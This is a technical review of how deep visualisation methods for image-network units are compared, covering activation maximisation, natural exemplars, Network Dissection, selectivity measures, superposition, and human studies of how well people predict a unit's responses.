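# Comparing deep visualisation methods: criteria, benchmarks and the problem of ground truth

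## What deep visualisation methods show and what a comparison needs

Deep visualisation is a group of techniques for making pictures of what an artificial neural network, or one small part of it, responds to. Researchers use them mainly on networks that process images, because people can look at the input directly. Different techniques often give different pictures for the same part of the same network. Anyone who wants to choose one, or claim that a new one is better than an old one, needs a way to compare them.

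### Units, layers and activations

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The last layer's numbers are the output, for instance one score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Training adjusts the weights (the multipliers in these computations) until the output is mostly right. Nobody decides in advance what a number in the middle layers should represent.

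A layer in a convolutional network applies each of its small filters at every position, so each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The network in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, and its fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 numbers each. Channel 151 in that layer has high values where a human, lion or cat face appears, although the training data had no class for faces.

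Here a *unit* means one such channel, or a single number in a layer (a neuron), and the unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image. For a channel, this is usually the average over positions. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses the sum, which is maximised by the same image. Vision transformers, a newer design, split the image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treat one entry of that list, pooled over all patches, as the equivalent of a channel. Many recent papers study the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, few of which are active for any one image. Researchers hope this will avoid polysemantic units, which respond strongly to several unrelated things. Visualisation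 methods can treat an autoencoder output like any other unit, because it is also a number that depends on the image.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the central method its name. They began from an older habit, looking up which images in a dataset drive a unit hardest, and pointed out that nothing obliges anyone to search only inside the dataset. One can search the space of all possible images. Some limit is necessary, because otherwise the activation may rise without end as the pixel values grow, and they fixed the overall size of the pixel values. Later authors mostly put a penalty in its place:

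x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and R(x) is a penalty that is large for images that look unnatural. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same formula but multiplies the penalty by a weight.

No one can try all images, so the search goes by small steps:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
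2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, that is, how much the activation would change if each pixel value rose a little. If raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 would raise the activation by 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Push the image back towards something natural, for example by blurring it slightly.
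6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the activation hardly rises any more.

Yosinski and colleagues write one round as x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x), where η is the step size and r is the operation in step 5. The round uses gradients as ordinary training does, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

Such a search finds a peak, but not necessarily the highest one. Erhan and colleagues checked this by starting the search nine times from different noise. On networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on natural patches of 12 by 12, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, this no longer held. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report that different starts often converge on similar images in later, larger networks, which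 they consider a defect. For example, a unit that responds to both human and lion faces may yield the same human face nine times. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing.

### The families of method

**Unconstrained optimisation** leaves out the penalty and step 5. The result is usually fine-grained noise. In the survey's example, an image optimised for a classifier's "bell pepper" output scores as a bell pepper but looks like nothing recognisable. Part of the cause seems to be the way networks shrink their grids from layer to layer, which puts checkerboard patterns into the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. They found that the five first-layer filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. Later layers may need larger weights on the fine filters to respond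 to them, and those weights then magnify fine detail when the gradient travels back to the pixels. An unconstrained image does show which input of any kind drives the unit high, but few people need to know that unless they work on attacks.

**Hand-made constraints** rule out particular kinds of unnatural image. Yosinski and colleagues combined four: shrinking all pixel values a little at each step, blurring, blanking the faintest pixels, and blanking the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got much cleaner pictures with two other techniques. First, they represented the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine (a Fourier parametrisation), and used the gradient to change the waves instead of the pixels. They scaled all frequencies to equal energy and decorrelated the colours. Second, before each of 2,560 steps,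 they randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes disrupt noise patterns that work only at one exact alignment, but an eye or a wheel remains effective.

These techniques are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi optimise waves for 1,000 steps, with random shifts, scalings and rotations. MACO, the variant used in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations*, fixes the strength of each wave and optimises only its phase.

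Such a picture shows which *fairly natural* image drives the unit hardest. It can be informative, but it exaggerates what the unit responds to, so it is a poor guide to what the typical input looks like. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. Their images for a face-selective region drove its predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did.

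**Learned image generators** replace the list of prohibitions with a second network. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image that resembles the photographs in its training data, and the gradient steps change the code. The search can then reach only images that the generator can produce. The pictures look far more like photographs, but Olah and colleagues and the survey both raise the concern that a realistic detail may come from the generator and owe nothing to the unit. Nguyen and colleagues offer some evidence that the generator does not override everything the network has learned. When they trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the generator produced pictures in the swapped colours, even though it had been trained on normal photographs. Colour is a coarse property, though, and the test leaves open what happens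 with shapes and backgrounds.

It helps to see that the constraints and the generators are versions of one idea. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from p(x), the probability of an image among natural images, and tilt it towards images that activate the unit:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

When β is zero, samples from q are ordinary photographs unrelated to the unit. As β grows, activation matters more and naturalness less. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives a(x) + log p(x)/β, which is the earlier formula with R(x) = −log p(x)/β. The penalty therefore encodes an assumption about how improbable an image is, and a blur or pixel penalty is a crude approximation of p. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a modern type of image generator, as a much better approximation, and draw many samples from q, whereas activation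 maximisation looks for its peak. A better p does not determine β, so two people using the same generator with different values of β will get different pictures of the same unit, even though both have followed the formula.

**Natural exemplars** are the photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most, often the top nine. They involve no optimisation and are realistic by construction. A researcher can also look at images from the middle and bottom of the activation range, which Olah and colleagues count as a large advantage. The weakness is that things in photographs occur together. Molnar notes that if the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, one cannot tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. The top nine may also leave out a whole kind of image that the unit responds to. For channel 2 of the fifth layer in Yosinski and colleagues' network,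 they were all dog faces, yet the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, and the optimised images partly showed this. Exemplars also depend on the dataset, and a different collection of photographs would give different ones.

**Heatmaps** mark the parts of a given image that influenced one output. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method of 2013 was an early example. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented saliency maps alongside optimised images for whole classes. Writers have used the names inconsistently since then. Olah and colleagues note that some authors have called heatmaps "feature visualization", and propose to keep that term for pictures of what a unit responds to in general. Heatmaps have their own tests and benchmarks.

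Ranking methods makes sense only when they are used to answer the same question. A heatmap of why a classifier labelled one photograph "husky" can't be ranked against an image optimised for the husky output, because even a perfect version of one couldn't replace the other. Exemplars show which photographs in a dataset most activate a unit, while synthetic images show which of all possible images would, but researchers nearly always use both to form a general idea of what the unit responds to. The two can fairly be compared by how good that general idea is.

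### Five meanings of "more efficient"

Even within one question, people who call a method better or more efficient may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that it is more *informative*, in that studying the picture helps people predict the unit's behaviour on new images. Or they may mean that it is more *faithful*, in that what appears in the picture comes from the network's computation and not from the blur, the generator or the choice of photographs. Zhou and colleagues use "faithful" more narrowly, for images that strongly activate the unit, and say that this often conflicts with closeness to natural images. On that definition, unconstrained noise is about as faithful as a picture can get. That result is defensible, since the unit does respond to the noise, but it is a reason not to treat high activation as sufficient.

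A method may also produce more *recognisable* pictures, ones in which people can name what they see, but these are not necessarily more informative. A generator that drew a crisp golden retriever for every unit would produce very recognisable pictures that did not help explain any of the units. A picture can also be informative without showing anything recognisable. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised an autoencoder feature inside an image generator and got only coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, with no visible object. The feature's natural exemplars had no object or texture in common, but they turned out to share a composition along the same diagonal, which the researchers say was not clear from the exemplars alone.

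The remaining two meanings concern the resources a method needs. Which method is *cheaper to run* depends on how many units one wants to see. Szokalski and Modrzejewski, who calibrated on 30 raw channels and 30 autoencoder features, needed about a minute per feature for optimisation on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Recording activations over the dataset took more compute than any other step. At that rate, optimisation for 5,000 units would take about 83 hours, whereas one pass over a dataset can record every unit in a layer together. Exemplars may therefore need more compute than optimisation for a few units but less for thousands.

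*Quicker to read* deserves more attention than it gets, because human time is often the scarcer resource. Molnar counts over 5,000 channels in Inception V1, a fairly old network, and more than 50,000 images if each channel gets a positive and a negative optimised image and eight photographs. At ten seconds an image, a figure chosen only for illustration, viewing 50,000 images would take about 139 hours. A slightly less informative method could well be the better choice if its images can be understood at a glance.

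### Forty pictures and an opinion

For most of the history of these methods, researchers have compared them by looking at pictures side by side. Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other methods, one that sampled images from a generative network with the unit held on, and one that added up filters from the layer below. They preferred activation maximisation's results, but admitted that "we do not have an objective measure" for the comparison. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked through the images and kept four. Olah and colleagues thought their wave-based pictures seemed a lot better, but added that differences in settings make a fair comparison hard.

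The 2019 survey compared the results of seven methods for the same classes and found the colours and global structure of the generator-based pictures the most natural, calling this "a subjective judgement". Its authors had developed the favoured method with colleagues three years earlier. I don't suspect bad faith, since anyone's judgement is shaped by the pictures they have made themselves. The survey ends by calling for rigorous ways to evaluate activation maximisation, arguing that a powerful image prior carries a higher risk of misleading pictures.

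Seven years later, that request has been only partly met. Szokalski and Modrzejewski, writing in May 2026, chose their settings by visual comparison and evaluated the results by eye because they found no accepted metric for human interpretability. Researchers have built several metrics, but they disagree about which of them, if any, measures understanding of a unit.

### Floor and ceiling

A measured score can mislead if we don't know what guessing would achieve and what the best possible reader could. Suppose that people study a picture made by method A, then choose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, and are right 70% of the time. In another laboratory, people study pictures made by method B, choose among four photographs, and are right 61% of the time. Method A has the higher score, but guessing would be right 50% of the time in its test and 25% of the time in method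 B's.

The *floor* is the score without any useful information, and the *ceiling* is the best score one can expect. The share of the available range that a method covers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the first test has a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 90%, method A gets (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5. If the second has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 85%, method B gets (61 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.6, which puts it ahead of A despite its lower raw score. A value of 0 means that the picture didn't help, 1 means that no better picture could improve the score, and a negative value means that the picture misled people. When the floor and ceiling are close together, small errors in either change the result greatly, and the test cannot separate good methods from bad.

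The floor for scores is usually chance, but people shown no visualisation may beat chance through some habit, such as picking the busier photograph. In that case, their measured score is the right floor. The ceiling is below 100% when some test images activate the unit almost equally, or when the reader, human or machine, cannot perceive the difference that matters.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can read images, an explanation of an autoencoder feature and asked which of two photographs activated the feature more. They tested 1,000 features with five pairs each. On bird photographs and features from the DINOv3 vision network, accuracy was 62.8% with a verbal description, 66.3% with top exemplars, 73.0% with top and bottom exemplars together, and 74.8% when the model was also shown reconstructed images with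 the feature turned down and up. From the lowest result to the highest, raw accuracy improved by about a fifth, but the margin above the 50% expected from guessing nearly doubled, from 12.8 points to 24.8.

The ceiling cancels out of that ratio when both methods use the same test, but it affects how much room for improvement remains. If the ceiling is 100%, the fullest explanation covers half the range between floor and ceiling; if it is 90%, the fullest explanation covers 62%. The 50% floor is uncertain because it is the accuracy expected from guessing. All five kinds of explanation that Gu and colleagues compare give the model some information, so none of them measures its accuracy without any. The ranking of methods also varies between datasets. With the same vision network, adding the reconstructions to the top exemplars raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% on bird photographs but lowered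 it from 74.7% to 71.4% on the general photographs of ImageNet.

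## Why a hidden unit has no given correct description

Gu and colleagues could mark every answer right or wrong because anyone can record a unit's activations for two photographs and see which is higher. No such record exists for what a unit *represents*. An output unit has a known target. People labelled some of the training photographs as huskies, and training raised the husky unit's activation on those and lowered it on the others. We therefore know what the unit is meant to do and can measure how well it does it. Training sets no such target for a hidden unit, so any description of it comes from people who examine it afterwards.

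People can mean at least five things by "what the unit represents": its complete input-output function, the input that activates it most, the inputs that typically activate it in real data, a human concept that matches it, or its effect on later layers. A small invented unit shows how much these answers can differ.

### One unit, five answers

Suppose that a hidden unit computes

a = max(0, 1.0·dog + 0.9·car − 0.2)

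where *dog* is 1 if the image shows a dog and 0 if not, and likewise for *car*. A photograph of a dog gives 0.8, a photograph of a car gives 0.7, and an empty street gives 0. An image that is a dog and a car at once gives 1.7, but no photograph in the dataset holds both.

A researcher who looks up the nine photographs that most activate a hidden unit finds nine dogs. Another, who runs activation maximisation on the same unit, gets a hybrid, perhaps a car bonnet with fur and a snout. A third, who plots the unit's activation for every photograph in the dataset, sees two groups, with dogs at 0.8 and cars just below. All three results are correct, because dogs are the strongest inputs in the dataset, the hybrid is the strongest input of all, and the activations across the dataset do form two groups. The results contradict each other only if each is taken to show what the unit represents.

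The problem with the **complete function** is that it leaves nothing out. Here it fits on one line because the inputs are already called "dog" and "car". In Yosinski and colleagues' network, a fifth-layer unit's function starts from 154,587 pixel values and includes everything the first five layers compute. Researchers already have that function, and it is what they are trying to understand. A useful description has to leave something out, and the function doesn't determine what that should be.

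The **strongest input** is well defined once the set of allowed images is fixed, but it is only a single point in that set. If the weight on *car* changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the hybrid gives 0.9, a dog 0.8 and a car alone 0. The hybrid is still the optimum, and the synthetic picture could look the same. Two units with the same best image can therefore behave differently on every photograph of a car, and a mathematical proof extends this point far beyond the example.

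The **typical input in real data** is closer to what most people want, since they will see the unit respond to ordinary photographs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes units by real photographs because synthetic images often lie outside the range of the training data. But typical inputs vary with the dataset, as top photographs do, and in a collection without dogs the same unit would be described as a car unit. The description also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. If cars are ten times as common as dogs, ten out of every eleven photographs that activate the unit show a car, even though the top nine all show dogs.

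The advantage of matching a unit to a **human concept** is that people can state the concept and check it. "Dog" partly fits the invented unit and "dog or car" fits it perfectly, but whether "dog or car" counts as a concept is a question about people. A unit can also respond to something simple that has no name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in the early layers of Inception V1 that respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. These units puzzled the researchers at first. They are probably used to find the edges of objects against a blurred background, but nobody would have had a word for this on a list of concepts.

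A unit's **effect on later layers** can suggest yet another description. Let a be the original unit's output, let a second hidden unit output 1 for any dog and 0 for any car, and let a unit in the next layer compute max(0, a − second unit). For a dog this gives max(0, 0.8 − 1) = 0, and for a car it gives 0.7. If the original unit feeds into nothing else, the network uses it only as evidence for a car, although its nine top photographs are dogs. This definition ignores which inputs activate the unit, and it also has trouble when several units do the same job. *Learned Features* reports 95 channels that match "dog" in one version of the VGG network. Removing any one of them might change little, but that would hardly show that the channel has nothing to do with dogs.

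Olah and colleagues avoid choosing between the definitions by collecting evidence for all of them. They give seven arguments that certain units in Inception V1 detect curves. Images optimised to activate the units show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial drawings of curves activate the units at the expected angle, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly. Rotating a photograph shifts the activation from one unit to its neighbour in the family. The incoming weights appear to implement a procedure for finding curves, later units combine the outputs to detect circles and spirals, and weights that the researchers set by hand reproduce much of the behaviour. When all this evidence agrees, the choice of definition hardly matters. However, the arguments do not rule out that the units also respond to some rare second kind of input. Several of the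 tests are also laborious for complicated units, since varying the angle of a dog's head, for example, requires a 3D model of a dog.

The same network contains a real unit similar to the dog-car unit, 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that these share and concluded that there is none, because the optimised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bodywork separately. Such polysemantic units also make later layers harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

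### Measuring how selective a unit is

Numerical measures of selectivity don't settle how to describe a hidden unit, because they conflict in the same way. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded 5,210 hidden units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. They then scored the same units with several published measures of selectivity.

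- *Precision* is the share of the 60 top photographs that belong to one class. Earlier researchers, who used human raters for this, called a unit an object detector above 0.75. A unit with 50 lamps among its top 60 photographs passes with 0.83.
- *Class-conditional mean activity selectivity* is (m − n)/(m + n), where m is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and n its average on everything else.
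- *Localist selectivity* demands that every photograph of one class activates the unit more than any photograph of any other class.
- *Informedness* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, at whichever threshold makes the difference largest.

Precision and the class averages made units look far more selective than the other measures did. No unit came close to localist selectivity. Even the units that scored as most selective failed to respond to much of their supposed class, responded to many photographs from other classes, or both.

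A class has about 720 correctly classified photographs, so the 60 that activate a unit most can cover at most about 8% of it, and precision doesn't measure the unit's response to the other 92%. Class averages hide the spread within a class. An average of 10 inside the class and 1 outside gives 9/11 = 0.82, whether every member of the class gives 10 or half of them give 20 and the rest nothing. Gale and colleagues recommend hit rates and false-alarm rates instead, which are more informative but also need care. A unit with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has an excellent informedness of 0.79. But 80% of 720 is 576 hits, and 1% of the other 720,816 photographs is about 7,200 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of the photographs above the threshold show something else.

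Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their test supports this if "object" means one of the classes the network was trained to output. A unit that responds to wheels would fail the test because many classes contain wheels, but it would have a clear description.

Another approach measures polysemanticity directly, without a list of classes. Dreyer and colleagues take a unit's top photographs, crop each to the part that matters for the activation, and pass the crops through a separate vision model that turns images with similar content into similar lists of numbers. Their *clarity* score is the average similarity over all pairs of crops, where 1 means that they all point the same way. For polysemanticity they split the crops into two groups with a standard clustering method, add up the lists in each group, and compute

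polysemanticity = 1 − similarity of the two sums

If the groups are cat faces and car fronts, with a similarity of 0.3, the unit scores 0.7. If both groups show dogs, with a similarity of 0.95, it scores 0.05.

In studies with more than 200 online participants, the scores had a correlation above 0.74 with people's judgements. By these measures, units were less clear in vision transformers than in the convolutional ResNets, and the narrow ResNet18 was comparatively polysemantic, possibly because it has to fit many features into few units. Penalising activation during training made units clearer and less polysemantic.

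The studies validate the scores only as a summary of how a set of pictures looks to people, not as evidence that the pictures are a fair sample of what the unit responds to. The dog-car unit would score as very clear, because the measure uses only the top photographs, which are all dogs. Dreyer and colleagues also mention a mismatch in the other direction. Zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are alike in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may treat them as quite different.

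### Human labels as the standard

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to supply a ground truth for hidden units. Its dataset, Broden, merges five collections of photographs that people had already labelled, and covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, textures and materials. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a program added one of eleven colour names to every pixel.

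The method treats each channel as if its job were to find one of these concepts:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the channel's grid of activations for each.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all photographs.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its photograph and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that people labelled.

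The comparison uses *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled, divided by the number marked, labelled or both. Bau and colleagues sum each count over all the photographs before dividing. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels of the first photograph and the channel marks 40 pixels, 20 of them on the dog. The intersection is 20 and the union is 120. In the second photograph, the channel marks none of an 80-pixel dog, which adds 80 to the union. In the third, it marks 50 pixels on a bed, which adds 50. The IoU over the three photographs is 20/(120 + 80 + 50) = 0.08.

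This channel would count as a dog detector because the cut-off is an IoU of only 0.04, yet it found just 11% of the dog pixels, and 78% of the pixels it marked were not dog. *Learned Features* shows a dog channel with an IoU of 0.203, but a channel can be called a detector with a much lower score. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks, so their comparisons between networks seem safer than any claim about a single channel.

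Because the marked area is fixed at 0.5% of all pixels, no channel can count as a detector for a concept that fills too much or too little of the photographs. If a concept fills 20% of all pixels, the IoU is only 0.5/20 = 0.025 even when the marked area lies entirely inside it. A concept that fills 0.01% of the pixels can reach at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Both figures assume that the channel marks its usual 0.5% in the photographs that count for the concept. For the dog-car unit, if dogs fill 2% of the pixels, the top 0.5% will all lie on dogs, so the unit gets an IoU of 0.25 for "dog", a very good score, and 0 for "car".

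Bau and colleagues say that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. According to *Learned Features*, 193 of the 512 channels in VGG's last convolutional layer matched nothing, and one can't tell from this whether they detect no coherent concept or one that Broden lacks. Even a match depends on which other concepts Broden includes. For one AlexNet channel, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The method also ignores strongly negative activations, although these can also be meaningful. *Learned Features* shows a unit in Inception V1 that activates most strongly for wheels and has its lowest activation for something with eyes.

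Bau and colleagues tested their automatic labels with human raters. Raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The rate for human labels is a sensible upper limit, so the method does fairly well on late layers and poorly on early ones, where Broden has few suitable words. Bau and colleagues did not report how often raters accept a wrong label, which would give a lower limit. They also left out the units for which raters had rejected the human label (62 of 256 in the fifth layer), which are presumably the hardest to label.

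A later version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), calls Broden "a ground truth set of exemplars" for visual concepts. This is accurate as a description of the photographs, because people marked where the dogs are. But those labels don't establish that any channel's task is to find dogs, and a channel with a low IoU may do something else perfectly well.

### Is the single unit the right thing to describe?

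All of this assumes that a unit is a natural thing to describe. It may not be, because a layer can hold the same information in other ways. Take one unit for dogs and one for cars, and replace them with two mixtures:

first = 0.71·dog + 0.71·car
second = 0.71·car − 0.71·dog

The change loses no information, since 0.71·(first − second) gives back *dog*. It rotates the layer's axes by 45 degrees. If the next layer begins by undoing the rotation, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before, but neither of the new units is a dog unit.

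Bau and colleagues tested whether meaningful directions are everywhere in a layer's representation. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer and counted how many different concepts the new channels matched. If they were, the rotation would change which concepts matched but not how many. The number fell gradually as the rotation increased, by 80% at full rotation. The rotation did not change how well the network classified, so classification accuracy does not determine how well a network's units match human words.

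Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. The rotation result is good evidence against that, but it only compares units with random combinations. Units could be much easier to interpret than those and still be harder to interpret than well-chosen combinations.

A concept may have a *distributed code*, in which several units represent it only in combination. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes experiments on language models by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in which many units were polysemantic but small combinations of them recovered concepts cleanly. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's units, and treat single units as a convenient special case. They suspect that networks spread features over several units to represent more features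 than they have units, which they call superposition.

Researchers have tried to recover the features in different ways. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits a polysemantic unit into purer features according to which parts of the network are active when the unit responds. Sparse autoencoders go further and learn a new set of directions, usually many more than the layer has units. If each direction had one clear meaning, the visualiser would at least have the right object to describe.

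Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested this on language models, using over 28,000 features from more than 600 autoencoders. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples that activated it strongly. Another used the explanation to rank three new examples by activation, one each from the feature's low, middle and high range. It ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

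The gap of 2.3 points is small. It appeared in about two thirds of the autoencoders and was not significant in two of the seven designs. More important here, both figures are far below 100%. Part of that shortfall may come from weak explanations or a weak judge rather than from mixed meanings, but it doesn't support the idea that a learned feature has one clean description. Zhang and Wang tested no vision networks, where the results could differ.

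Zhang and Wang also found many near-duplicates among the dominant features, and for one pair, defining features by their inputs gives a different answer from defining them by their effects. The first feature was active on "the", the second on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together, so judged by their inputs they are two different features. When Zhang and Wang added either direction to the network's activations in places where both features were inactive, the effects on the output were almost the same (a similarity of 0.94). Judged by its effect on later layers, the pair is one feature with two triggers.

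Changing the object of study therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a definition. Zhang and Wang accept this when they define "one meaning" relative to a set of concepts fixed in advance at a stated level of detail. For example, "dog" may count as one concept for one purpose and as a hundred breeds for another.

### A property that does have an exact answer

Some questions about hidden units have answers that nobody needs to argue about. The *maximum receptive field* of a unit is the region of the image that can influence it at all, and it follows from the design of the network. If each position in a layer covers r pixels and neighbouring positions lie j pixels apart, a window k positions wide on top of that layer covers

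r + (k − 1)·j

pixels. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and sit 4 pixels apart, so a window three positions wide on top of them covers 11 + 2·4 = 19 pixels. The calculation needs no photographs and no list of concepts, and any heatmap that marks a pixel outside the region is simply wrong.

This is only an outer limit. Most people want the *effective* receptive field, the part that makes a noticeable difference in practice, and that can't be determined as exactly. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether it can be found with a standard technique from neuroscience, which locates a cell's receptive field by showing an animal simple bars of light. Fu showed 33,984 black and white bars of different lengths, widths, angles and positions to the units of three networks, and for each unit added up the bars that produced at least half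 of its maximum response. He judged the results against heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method, averaged over the 100 image patches that activated the unit most.

In AlexNet's second layer, the two methods' estimates of the horizontal centre of the region that raises a unit's activation correlated at 0.81. Agreement fell quickly in deeper layers. It declined in much the same way in VGG16, but rose and fell without a clear trend in ResNet18. One third-layer unit in AlexNet responded to a magenta spot near the centre, but mapping with black and white bars placed its receptive field on the wrong side. Coloured bars corrected the result for that unit but did not change the general decline. The most likely reason is that bars are poor stimuli for deep units. In AlexNet, the best black and white bar produced less than half the average response to the ten best natural patches.

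Even with a standard in place, the choice of score affected the result. When Fu correlated the maps pixel by pixel, he found no trend across AlexNet's layers, because most pixels in both maps are close to zero and so agree. IoU on the active regions did show a decline. He noted that IoU scores a near miss the same as a distant one, so he also compared the centres.

The standard was an estimate, and Fu puts "ground truth" in quotation marks in places. He checked it by covering small squares of the image with noise and measuring how much the activation changed, and the two kinds of map agreed almost perfectly. This is only partly reassuring, because he measured the agreement with the pixel correlation he had warned about, and both maps came from the unit's strongest natural patches. If a unit responded to a different part of the image for some rarer kind of input, neither map would show it,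 just as the top nine photographs don't show the cars. An exact answer about what a unit responds to requires someone to set the response in advance, by planting a trigger in a network or building an artificial unit from a known formula.

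## Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

Researchers can measure how strongly a unit responds to any photograph, so they can test how informative a visualisation method is without planting a trigger or first agreeing on what the unit represents. They show people the pictures that the method produces, ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs, and count the correct answers.

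Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described this kind of test in 2017. In the early studies, people tried to predict a network's final decision. Researchers in Tübingen then applied the test to hidden units in experiments published from 2020 onwards.

### Which photograph activates the unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic images with natural exemplars on Inception V1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen, and nine that minimise its activation on the other. Between them were two new photographs, the query images, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. Participants clicked on the photograph they thought activated the unit, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then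 saw the right answer. They had no time limit.

The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images made using Olah and colleagues' method with its published settings. In a control condition, participants saw only the two query photographs. The researchers had intended the ImageNet photographs as a simple baseline.

Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, and each judged 45 units in all three conditions. They chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with natural exemplars, which were photographs from a dataset (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images they did little better than guessing, so the query photographs alone did not reveal the answer. Synthetic images therefore helped people predict a unit's response, but natural exemplars helped more. On correct answers, participants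 were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars than with synthetic images, and more often fully confident.

In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 units, the researchers varied the number of reference images. With a single activating image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image (the paper's abstract gives 65%). With nine high and nine low references, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images, so the extra images helped more when they were photographs. The low references matter because they let people answer by elimination. Anyone who recognises which query photograph belongs with the low references can work out the answer, even if the activating images make no sense to them.

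Thirteen of the 23 participants were lay people. The researchers told them only that a computer program had favourite images and asked which photograph would be another favourite. The lay participants did about as well as the experts (p = 0.44). The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the task doesn't require much knowledge of neural networks.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the units that researchers choose for publication make the method look better than it is. The first experiment used 45 units, nine of which Olah and colleagues or the experimenters themselves had picked as easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly higher on these nine than on random units, so by this measure the published selections make the method look at most a little better than it is. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but it was when the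 researchers pooled both (p = 0.035).

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the comparison online on nine of the original units, with 260 crowd workers, half in each condition. The natural exemplars led by a larger margin than in the first laboratory experiment.

| Participants | Reference images | Synthetic images | Natural exemplars |
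|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, laboratory | 9 high, 9 low | 82% | 92% |
| 23 people, laboratory | 9 high, 9 low | 72% | 91% |
| 23 people, laboratory | 1 high | 64% | 73% |
| 260 crowd workers, online | 9 high, 9 low | 65% | 84% |

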